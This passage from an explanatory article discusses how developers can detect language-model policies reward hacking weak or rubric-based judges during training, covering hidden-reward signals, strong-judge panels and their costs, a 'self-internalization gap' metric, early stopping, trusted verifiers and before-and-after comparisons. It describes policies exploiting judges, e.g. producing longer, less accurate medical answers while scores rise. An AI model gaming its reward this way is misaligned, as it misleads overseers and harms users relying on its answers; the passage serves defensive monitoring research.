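Prime Intellect found another signal in the spread of the hidden reward within a group, which peaked within two steps of the point where half of the responses contained the rewarded word. One of its runs cost $0.64, so developers can study such patterns very cheaply. In a real run, though, they would have to know which pattern to track.

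A panel of strong judges gives more direct evidence. Scale AI's panel graded responses to 300 prompts at each of about 19 checkpoints. At Handshake AI's price for Claude Opus, three judges would cost about $120 per checkpoint, or $2,300 for the run. Training used 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $1,150 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. Monitoring the run this way could therefore cost more than the processors, although a developer could spend less by checking less often.

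The Scale AI researchers propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. They give the policy a prompt along with its rubric and have it write ten responses. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and with the prompt alone. For a response *o* of |*o*| tokens to a prompt *x* with rubric *C*, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}$$

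averaged over all the responses, where π is the probability that the policy assigns. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.3. If later training raises the second number to −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means that the policy has come closer to writing unprompted what it would write if it could see the criteria.

In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and the correlation between the gap and the score over training was at least 0.91. The weak judge's own reward could not be used to find this peak, because it kept rising until the end of training or very near it. Each check uses 3,000 new responses. A training step in the medical runs produced about 2,100 responses, so checking every 25 steps adds about 6% to the number the policy generates.

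Stopping training at the right time recovers only part of the lost performance. In the weak medical run, the best stopping point according to the gap was step 250, when the policy scored 29.1% on HealthBench, compared with 27.7% at step 450. Using the strong judge would have raised the score to 31.6%. The gap also can't be used to detect what a rubric omits, because it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving while the answers became longer and less accurate.

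Developers could also use a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. When Egashira and colleagues did this once every ten steps, policies that had stalled mostly recovered. Policies that had collapsed needed it every other step. Using Claude Opus as the trusted verifier in a HealthBench run would cost about $1,300 for every tenth step or $6,400 for every other step. Unlike the program in the arithmetic experiment, Opus makes mistakes.

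The check that exposed the rubrics' omissions is probably one of the cheapest. Comparing the trained and untrained models on 500 prompts takes 3,000 judge calls if three judges each see the two responses in both orders. Handshake AI paid just over a cent per call to Claude Opus. Even if longer texts made each call several times as expensive, the comparison would cost less than $200. A developer needs to run it only before deciding whether to keep the trained policy.
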